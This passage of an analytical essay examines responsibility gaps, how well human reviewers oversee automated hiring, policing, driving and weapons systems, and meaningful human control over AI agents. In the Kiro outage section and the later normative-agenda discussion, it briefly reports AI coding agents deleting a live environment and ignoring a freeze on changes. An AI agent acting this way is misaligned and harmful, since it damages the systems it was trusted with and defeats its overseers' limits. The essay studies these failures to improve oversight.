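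Asking separate questions is good practice, and it shows that a victim may have several valid claims even if one fails. But it doesn't close the culpability gap. A full investigation might still find that nobody deserves blame, and Sparrow would still think something was missing.

### Could a gap be welcome?

Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are good. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs someone, and the person who chooses may suffer for it afterwards. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for years whichever patient she saves. If software made the choice, she would be spared that guilt.

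*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers a more general reason not to fear responsibility gaps, which is that other practices can serve the purposes of blame. An engineer can sometimes prevent future harm by fixing the software, and a funeral affirms that the victim mattered.

Victims could object that the people who make the decisions get the comfort while someone else bears the harm. The family of the patient who died might well forgive the doctor, but they would be less likely to forgive a hospital that told them the software had decided and there was nobody to talk to. A funeral honours the dead but doesn't tell the family why the hospital chose the other patient. Even if the hospital delegates the choice to software, it must still choose the rule the software follows, and someone can defend that rule without having to face two dying patients. So it may be good to relieve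 the doctor of guilt, but only if the hospital still owes the family an answer. This reasoning would not excuse a company that welcomed gaps in responsibility for its own convenience.

### Three cases

The objections leave a much narrower version of Matthias's argument. Nobody is to blame for a harm if the decision to use the machine was reasonable, everyone took proper precautions, and nobody could have foreseen the harm specifically enough to do more to prevent it. Such a harm creates a true responsibility gap only if someone ought to be to blame for it.

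The haulage firm's rejected applicant does not face a responsibility gap. If the vendor's head of product hid test results and the recruiter stopped checking rejections, both are at fault. Suppose instead that everyone was careful, the ranker treated older people fairly, and it gave her a low score only because of an odd phrase in her CV. Then perhaps nobody is to blame. But an honest mistake about one application is not a harm that someone must be blamed for, and she needs an explanation and a second look.

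Suppose that local police stop a driver because the US Border Patrol's number plate system flagged her route as suspicious, when she makes long trips to visit a sick parent. Imagine that one car in 10,000 carries smuggled goods, and that the system flags 90% of those cars and 1% of the rest. Out of a million cars, it flags 90 that carry smuggled goods and about 10,000 that don't, so more than 99% of the flagged drivers are innocent. The agency could easily have predicted that thousands of innocent drivers would be stopped, even though nobody could have predicted that she would be one of them. It chose to use the system anyway, and an officer chose to stop her. If she can't find out why she was stopped, she faces an accountability gap.

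Of the three cases, a driverless crash is the most likely to leave no one to blame, although someone is to blame for most real crashes. Uber's managers were negligent in Tempe. In the Cruise case, a human driver caused the first collision, and the possibility of someone being trapped under a car is specific enough that engineers could have planned for it. A better candidate would be a crash in which a thoroughly tested taxi, with a far better record than human drivers, hits a cyclist because the mirror she is carrying reflects an empty road. A human driver who hit a clearly visible cyclist would probably be to blame for not looking properly. The taxi can't be careless in that way, and its makers may have been as careful as anyone could ask.

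In that case, no one is to blame for the crash. This is probably not a true responsibility gap, because the company can explain the crash, compensate the cyclist and change the software, and it is hard to see what she would gain from blaming an engineer who did nothing wrong. The relatives of the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example have a stronger claim that someone ought to be to blame. If an army could not say in advance who would be to blame, that would be a good reason not to use the aircraft.

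## Does a human reviewer restore control?

Organisations often respond to the worry that nobody decided by having a person check what the software produces. This is one form of human oversight, which means any arrangement for people to monitor, review, correct or stop an automated system. The haulage firm's recruiter was supposed to check a sample of rejections every week but stopped doing so. If the recruiter resumes these checks, whether the firm controls its rejections will depend on what the recruiter knows, how much time the recruiter has, and what happens when the recruiter disagrees with the platform.

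### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that the software lacks. The haulage firm's ranker gave the dispatcher a score of 64 based on her CV. A recruiter who has only that CV and the score can disagree with the ranker, but has little basis for judging her more accurately. A phone call to her last employer would add new information. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recalls an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed in 1983: an organisation automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine.

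Reviewers also need enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. A competent reviewer knows the software's typical mistakes as well as the work itself. A recruiter who has never seen a CV parser skip a job title inside a table won't think to check for that error.

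Formal authority to overrule the software is not enough if overruling it is risky for the reviewer. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which affected how much help they got. Advisers could change the category. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser who follows the program can point to it if the decision turns out to be wrong, but has to explain a mistake made by overruling it.

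Faas and colleagues also stress motivation, a condition they take from earlier work on effective oversight. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly has a reason not to examine the rejections closely.

### When review adds errors

Even a well-placed reviewer can make the results worse, because people reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose the software gets 5% of 10,000 decisions wrong, and the reviewer catches 30% of those errors but also reverses 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 150 of the 500 wrong decisions, leaving 350, but reverses 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. The total is then 540 errors, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

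For any yes-or-no decision, the error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

- e is the software's error rate.
- c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches.
- w is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses.

Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w, which means that more than half of the reviewer's reversals must be right. In the example, 150 of the 340 reversals were right, or 44%. An organisation can check this with fairly little work, because it only has to re-examine the reversals, not the thousands of decisions the reviewer left alone.

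Whether a human reviewer reduces errors depends partly on how often the software is wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors and reverses 2% of correct decisions reduces total errors only if the software is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If an upgrade cuts the software's error rate from 10% to 5%, the same reviewer, working just as well as before, now adds more errors than they remove.

Counting errors treats them as equally serious, which they often aren't. A benefits agency might let its staff reverse refusals but not approvals. Wrongly reversing a refusal then costs the agency a payment, while failing to reverse a wrongful refusal leaves someone without income. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a mistaken payment, it is worth making 190 mistaken payments to fix 150 wrongful refusals.

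### More decisions than anyone can check

Reviewing a thousand decisions a day at six minutes each takes 100 hours, a full day's work for about 14 people. An organisation with two reviewers has perhaps 15 hours, which allows 54 seconds per decision. Or the reviewers can spend six minutes on each of 150 decisions and leave the other 850 unreviewed.

Reviewing fewer decisions can produce better results if the organisation knows where the mistakes are. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions over ten days and gets 500 of them wrong. Of all the decisions, 1,500 are close to the cut-off, and these include 300 of the errors. The reviewers are as good as the one in the earlier example.

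| What people review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 decisions | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| The 1,500 borderline decisions | 90 | 24 | 434 |

The reviewers help with the borderline cases because the software is wrong on 20% of them, well above the 6.25% error rate at which this kind of reviewer introduces as many errors as they correct. But errors can also occur far from the cut-off. A parser that misses someone's last three jobs may put a good candidate at the bottom of the list, so the organisation should also check a small random sample of the other cases.

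Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that when programmers approve code written by AI agents, approval becomes a formality beyond a certain volume, however conscientious the reviewer is. They call the rate at which agents produce decisions G, and the rate at which a person can properly check them H. In an example with two reviewers and 1,000 decisions a day, G is 1,000 and H is 150. While G is no higher than H, the reviewer can understand each change before approving it. As G rises above H, the time for each decision shrinks, eventually falling below the minimum anyone would need to understand the change. The reviewer then has to rely on a substitute, such as a passing result from automated tests. The approval looks the same in the records either way.

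Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a "responsibility vacuum", because nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it. They add that more automated tests make the problem worse, since reviewers with no extra time will read the test results instead of the code. Better tests could still reduce the number of faulty changes, even if reviewers understand the code less well, and the people who depend on the software probably care more about faults than about the reviewers' understanding.

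Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and they offer no data. The arithmetic is convincing, but the responsibility vacuum also depends on assumptions, including that each decision needs its own sign-off, that nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole, and that the organisation prefers speed to careful checking. Managers can change all of these. A manager who gives two people 1,000 decisions a day can work out that each decision will get less than a minute, and so meets both the knowledge and control conditions for blame. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves suggest making someone responsible for whole batches or systems instead of for each decision. A reviewer who can't keep up also has some responsibility to say so.

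### What people do with bad advice

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. For example, a recruiter might reject a driver whom the platform lists as unlicensed, even though the licence is on the driver's CV. Automation bias can also lead people to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists, including experienced ones, were much less accurate.

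The obvious remedies for automation bias are not reliable. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations can also mislead people. In another experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. People can also trust a system too little. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, review research in which users rejected accurate systems after seeing a single obvious failure.

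*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested how biased advice affects hiring. Its 528 participants, recruited online, chose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that the researchers had simulated but presented as coming from an AI system.

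Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant preference for either group. For high-status jobs, some recommendations favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, a rate the researchers based on real language models. Participants who received this advice favoured white candidates 75% of the time. When all the recommendations went to one group, participants resisted slightly, favouring that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. Even participants who called the advice poor let it influence some of their choices.

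Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

These participants were not professional recruiters, and they had little reason to resist any particular recommendation, because four of the five candidates could do the job. Having several qualified candidates is realistic, though. Each choice of one good candidate over another looks reasonable, so a recruiter who reviews applications one by one can't see the bias, which shows only in the totals.

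Professionals followed advice less closely but still picked up its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an online experiment by the European Commission's research service, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, such as adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had done it well.

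Some of the professionals decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, so the warning made no apparent difference. They followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

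That slight influence changed the overall pattern across thousands of choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since most would have earned more by following either model every time. So a reviewer can ignore a lot of good advice and still pass on the software's discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

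Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer but more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared three ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, especially when they deliberated longer. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then searched for more people. These recruiters could add candidates the software had missed, which someone who only approves rejections can't do. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. Also, the fairness of a list doesn't show whether employers hired the right people from it.

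Child welfare screening is another case in which staff corrected a tool. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect in a Pennsylvania county to help staff decide which families to investigate. Green cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They probably knew details of each report that the score left out, which would have given them a better basis for disagreeing than a recruiter has with only a CV and a score.

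### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks successes like this are too rare to justify the laws that rely on them. He surveyed 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by software, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others require that a person be able to overrule the software. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the term.

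His first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Detaining someone against a program's advice can be justified, since a judge may know something the program doesn't, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

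Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if scores must never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do change sentences, the court should have examined whether they were good enough. This is a strong reply to the court's reasoning but a weaker argument against scores in general, since a judge can give evidence some weight without letting it decide the outcome.

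Oversight rules can also move blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Managers can take credit for buying the algorithm if it works, and if it fails, they can say that an adviser should have noticed. The adviser is then in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame because they have formal authority over a system that someone else designed and chose.

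Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. The agency would have to include evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves on what staff do without it. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

### Testing reviewers and redesigning the job

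In more recent proposals, researchers accept much of Green's criticism but try to define effective oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a recruiter's signature on every rejection would not be enough to show that the haulage firm's oversight was effective.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight usually needs at least three layers. At the haulage firm, a recruiter could correct individual rejections before the emails went out. An analyst could compare pass rates by age every month and have the vendor retrain the model if older applicants did worse. A compliance officer could check that the firm was meeting its legal duties and require changes if it wasn't. The analyst could detect the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues simulated, which the recruiter could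 not.

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for the law to require tests of human oversight. A firm can run such a test by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work. Suppose it plants 100 errors and 400 correct decisions, and the reviewers catch 30 of the errors and wrongly reverse eight correct decisions. These rates are the same as in the earlier example, but the sample is small. The reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be from 22% to 40%, and their rate of wrong reversals from 1% to 4%. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the firm still wouldn't know whether the reviewers were helping, so it would need a larger test.

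Some decisions have no known right answer to test against. A firm can check whether an applicant has a driving licence, but not which of two applicants would have been the better dispatcher. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that fairness in European discrimination law depends on context and judgement, which makes it hard to prove that software unduly influenced a reviewer. For such decisions, a firm could randomly assign some to reviewers who see the software's advice and others to reviewers who don't, then compare the overall results, as Gaudeul and colleagues did.

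Other proposals concern the reviewer's job. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and decent working conditions, and making sure they don't suffer for overruling the software. If staff rely heavily on a system that officially only advises them, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat that system as if it were deciding alone. Medsker and Virmani want anyone who approves an AI agent's action to see why the agent proposes it, what data the agent used and whether the action can be undone. They also want the system to block the action until that person approves it.

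Faas and colleagues found that their workshop participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI system reached its results, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with other reviewers. They turned these wishes into twelve considerations for designing reviewers' screens.

These proposals are sensible, but they come from workshops, theory and past failures, not from trials showing that a redesigned job leads to fewer harmful decisions. They answer Green's claim that policies leave oversight undefined better than his claim that people can't provide that oversight. His demand for evidence before an agency uses a system is still reasonable, especially for sentencing or benefits. If a test shows that reviewers don't help, the agency should improve the software, change the reviewers' job or stop using the system. Adding reviewers under the same conditions would probably just cost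 more.

### Was the Kiro outage "user error"?

The dispute over the December 2025 outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro is about who should take the blame when a person formally controls an agent. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon responded in a public statement that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. Gizmodo pointed out that a person had not made the mistake in this case, though it accepted that one could have.

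Both explanations can be true. The agent could not have deleted the system without the permissions, and it would have done no damage with them if it had chosen a smaller repair. But Amazon's comparison with other tools leaves out how likely each is to misuse the same access. Suppose that, with the same permissions, an engineer would delete a live system once in 100,000 repairs and an agent once in 1,000. Giving the agent that access would then be 100 times as risky, and whoever decided to do so should have to defend the decision.

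It is also unclear who made the "user error." It could have been the engineer who started the job, the person who configured the access, or a manager who set no separate rules for agents. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had pushed employees to use Kiro instead of competitors' tools, so management had at least some part in exposing the company's systems to the agent.

An Amazon spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure what it can do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If an engineer saw a clear request to delete the live system and approved it, "user error" is a fair description. It is less fair if the engineer had been approving dozens of routine requests a day, because people who get too many warnings tend to stop reading them. If the agent had standing permission and asked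 nobody, as Medsker and Virmani's account implies, the mistake was in how someone set it up.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A second engineer could prevent a similar deletion if she saw the command before it ran, understood that it would take the service offline and had the power to block it. She would be less likely to notice it among 200 changes agents had sent her that day, so Amazon would also need to limit what its agents can delete.

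## What would count as real human control, and how can responsibility be divided?

An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands may not control the process in a way that would make it fair to blame her. Diplomats and campaigners faced the same problem with autonomous weapons. Many agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had worked out what this required of a weapon's designers and users. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, which other researchers have since applied to cars, surgical robots and medical software.

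### From guidance control to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of how people control their own actions. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process that led to the action respond to reasons, so a strong enough reason to act differently would usually have changed what she did. A woman with agoraphobia may see that she ought to go outside and help someone, but her phobia prevents that reason from affecting what she does.

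The process must also be her own. She has to understand that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of them. Brainwashing fails this test, but tossing a coin to settle an important matter passes it, because the person tossing it knows that the result is random and can't blame the coin.

Under this theory, people can be responsible without having the power to escape all outside causes, so handing part of a decision to a machine doesn't automatically end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act. At the haulage firm, this process includes the parser, the ranker, the manager's cut-off and the recruiter's checks.

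The tracking condition requires this whole process to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This means it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. Even its correct answers depended on the wrong feature, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

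The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may fairly hold that person responsible for its effects. It isn't enough for one person to understand the system and another to accept responsibility for it.

The name "tracing" comes from cases like the drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash is traced back to the decision to drink. In the same way, pilots should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. The designers have a duty to make that check possible. A hiring vendor that refuses every outside audit neglects this duty.

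### Testing a CV screen and a driverless taxi

The haulage firm could test tracking by changing one fact in a CV at a time. The dispatcher's score should stay the same if the firm changes only the dates of her qualifications, and it should fall if the firm removes her experience of planning routes. The firm's ranker fails the first test, even if most of the people it recommends turn out to be good dispatchers. Tracking applies to the whole process, so the recruiter could have made up for this failure, but the recruiter had stopped checking.

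The tracing condition is harder to judge. Suppose the vendor's head of product knows that the ranker marks down older qualifications, but thinks fair hiring is the customer's job. The manager accepts responsibility for hiring, but doesn't know about the penalty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar military case, in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who overestimate what it can do. They conclude that no one in that case meets the condition.

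Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition is looser than this example suggests. The head of product was surely "in a position to understand" that rejected applicants might object, and so meets the definition as written. The looser reading works for assigning blame, because people shouldn't escape blame by declining to feel responsible. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm. The stricter reading is better for that purpose, since nobody who knew about the penalty thought it was their job to remove it.

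A driverless taxi should respond to traffic law and to some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but not to everything its passenger wants. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses failed to respond to a reason for stopping that nobody disputes. A company can also improve tracking by changing where its cars drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it drove in a lane separate from them.

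The taxi's passenger doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, and a remote worker who answers an occasional question probably doesn't either. The best candidate is a senior person at the company who knows where the software fails and can take the cars off the road. Britain's law requires a company to take responsibility for each automated car, but that doesn't guarantee that such a person exists. A company also can't create one simply by assigning someone the role. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, says that naming the safety driver as responsible would not have been enough in the Tempe crash, because she would also have needed suitable training and a car designed so that she could act on her responsibility.

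Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knows that a weapon can't follow the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful control over it and is culpable because of that control. The same is true of an employer who tells a hiring platform to reject everyone over 55.

### Whose reasons should count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose. Almost any working product responds to somebody's reasons. The haulage firm's manager wants a dispatcher who can start on Monday, while the applicant wants the firm to judge her on her work.

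The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should respond to reasons that actually count in favour of an action, whatever its users want. Kozlovski objects that a gambler might ask a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to bet his child's college fund. The plan is terrible, but it isn't clear that the car should refuse. Designers could avoid this problem by fixing in advance which moral questions the car takes into account. It might refuse to drive across a neighbour's flower bed but ignore why a passenger wants to go somewhere.

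Veluwenkamp also noticed a problem with tracking good reasons. If everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, a machine that responds to that reason isn't under any particular person's control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many of people's reasons come from their roles. A research group leader has to protect unpublished drafts because of her position, so an AI agent that protects them is responding to her reasons. This identifies whose reasons they are, but not which should take priority when two of her roles conflict.

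Kozlovski describes how Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish immediate reasons, such as wanting to brake now, from more distant ones, such as wanting to get home safely. Under their rule, a car should follow an immediate reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her car but doesn't slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes control back. The rule works well there because safety is the more distant reason, but it helps less when two distant reasons conflict, such as hiring the most productive person and giving every applicant a fair hearing.

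### Measuring tracking

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a system tracks better as it responds better to its controllers' reasons. An organisation can measure this for one reason at a time. Suppose the hiring vendor makes every qualification on 1,000 CVs ten years more recent and changes nothing else. If 120 applicants rise above the cut-off, the age of a qualification decided the outcome in 12% of cases.

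Such a test covers only the reasons somebody thinks to test. The results also don't add up to a single score for control, because there is no agreed way to weigh attention to experience against a penalty on age.

Kozlovski raises the more basic problem that reasons often don't determine a best choice. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better. The two aren't exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't settle the matter. A haulage firm might face the same difficulty in choosing between a candidate with 20 years' experience and one who speaks the drivers' three languages. If the platform scores them 81 and 79, it creates a ranking that the reasons don't support.

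The platform could pass such cases to a person, but if they are common, it would hand over most of its work. The firm could instead decide beforehand to value languages more, and defend that choice if asked. Kozlovski accepts that for judging blame, it may be enough to know that a decision didn't rest on clearly bad reasons. A hiring screen can satisfy tracking by this more modest standard even if no single candidate is best.

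### Does someone have to be able to step in?

Critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro think that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because a commander who plans carefully and understands the weapon can control it without being present at the time of the attack. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) describes a stricter view held by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. They want people to make the decisions about life and death, be accountable for the weapon, and act as a failsafe by intervening if it malfunctions.

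The tracking condition itself partly supports the stricter view, because reasons can change after a machine starts. A weapon like Harpy, which has no link to an operator, can't respond to news that reaches its commander after launch. The commander controls it only if the mission is so short and limited that important news is very unlikely.

How much people must be able to intervene to have real control depends on how fast the facts change and how fast people can act. A remote worker can't prevent a driverless taxi crash that develops in half a second, so a stop button would add little, but the company can still ground its fleet when it discovers a defect. Lack of time is no excuse in automated hiring, because an employer loses almost nothing by holding rejections for a day while a person reviews them.

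### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the debate should be about whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, rather than about responsibility gaps. In their view, a harm caused by a machine is either blameless, in which case there is no responsibility gap, or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. If the risk is unacceptable, they say there is a "control gap", which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate.

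A driverless taxi that passes stopped school buses has causal control over its speed, but doesn't use that control as children's safety requires. This control gap exists on the taxi's first day, whereas a responsibility gap arises only after someone is hurt. "Control gap", the newer term, is therefore more useful to an inspector, who can look for such gaps and order the company to close them.

It is less useful to someone already injured, who wants to know who should answer for the injury. It also doesn't settle Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers, whose relatives might still think someone should be to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the old concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". That seems sensible, since a vendor that doesn't know about a fault needs better tests, while one that knows but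 can't prevent the harm needs a different design.

### A duty held in advance

AI agents that take hundreds of small steps are especially hard to oversee one step at a time. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent answers her email and arranges her meetings. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary or a minor topic. But over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every message, but if she only read occasional summaries, she might notice the pattern too late to help a student.

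Baum and colleagues want her to do much of the oversight beforehand, by writing a "normative agenda". This sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what it did and revises the agenda. The haulage firm's agenda might require its platform to ignore the age of qualifications, never to treat a blank field as a missing licence, and to refer anyone within ten points of the cut-off to the recruiter. The last rule would have sent the applicant, who scored 64, to the recruiter.

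An agenda gives no control if nothing makes the agent follow it, as Lemkin found when his coding agent ignored the freeze on changes. Baum and colleagues say organisations should wait to use agents for high-risk work until developers can build ones that follow such an agenda.

They also argue that the research leader already has a duty to guard against harms such as leaked drafts and neglected students, and that she carries it out by writing and revising the agenda. As in Kiener's account of answerability, she must answer for such a harm even if her agenda was reasonable, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. If the agent ignored a good agenda, its provider must also answer in full.

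Kozlovski describes an HR executive, Herbert, who follows an accredited hiring system without knowing that it is biased against Black women. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert isn't answerable, because he can't give the system's reasons. By contrast, Baum and colleagues hold that a person still has a right to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct those reasons. Their view of answerability is better, because Herbert can still explain why he trusted the accreditation and what he did to check it. If he did nothing, that is important for the rejected applicant to know.

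Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They also leave aside cases in which several people share oversight or the overseer is an institution. Their account therefore fits the research leader much better than the haulage firm, where the vendor, the manager and the recruiter would each control part of the agenda.

### Degrees of causal responsibility

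Even if several people must answer in full, an investigator may want to know how much each one's choice mattered. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make one party's choice decisive, meaning that changing that choice alone would then change the outcome. If no changes could make it decisive, its degree of responsibility is zero.

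Suppose 11 people vote 11–0 for a proposal. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of the others had voted against it, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. The number of other votes that must change before a voter becomes decisive, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, k is 0 for each member of the majority, so each has a degree of 1. The five who voted against have a degree of 0.

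These figures add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so they aren't shares of a fixed total. They still improve on asking only whether the outcome would have happened anyway, which would clear all 11 voters after a unanimous vote. Thompson's adjusted causal test also avoids that result, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

The same method works for the haulage firm. Suppose the applicant scored 64 because the ranker took off ten points for her older qualifications. She would have passed without the penalty, with a cut-off of 60, or if a recruiter had read her CV and put her through. Each choice was decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

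Now suppose that the penalty took only five points off her score, and that the parser took off another five by missing a job. Correcting either fault alone would have raised her score to 69, which still fails. Correcting one would have changed the result only if the other had already been corrected, so each fault now has a k of 1 and a degree of 1/2.

| Choice | One ten-point fault | Two five-point faults |
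|---|---|---|
| Penalising older qualifications | 1 | 1/2 |
| Using a parser that missed a job | – | 1/2 |
| Setting the cut-off at 70, not 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Not reading her CV | 1 | 1 |

In the second case, the manager's figure is twice the figure for the penalty, even if the vendor's head of product hid the test results and the manager chose a normal cut-off in good faith. The measure counts what would have changed the outcome but leaves out what people knew and what their duties were, so a causal share alone doesn't establish a share of blame.

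An organisation can also change each person's degree of responsibility by changing its approval rules. If three managers approve a product and any one could have blocked it, each has a degree of 1. If one approval would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/3. Adding unnecessary approvers therefore makes everyone look less responsible, although the product and the harm are the same.

Chockler and Halpern address part of the problem with a separate "degree of blame", which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

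This makes the recruiter's figure much smaller in the haulage firm's case. If the recruiter should have checked 20 of 800 rejections chosen at random, the check had only a 1-in-40 chance of including this applicant, so the recruiter's degree of blame for her rejection would be at most 1/40. That is a fair estimate of how likely the missed check was to matter to her, but it understates the recruiter's fault, because the recruiter had neglected the whole task for months.

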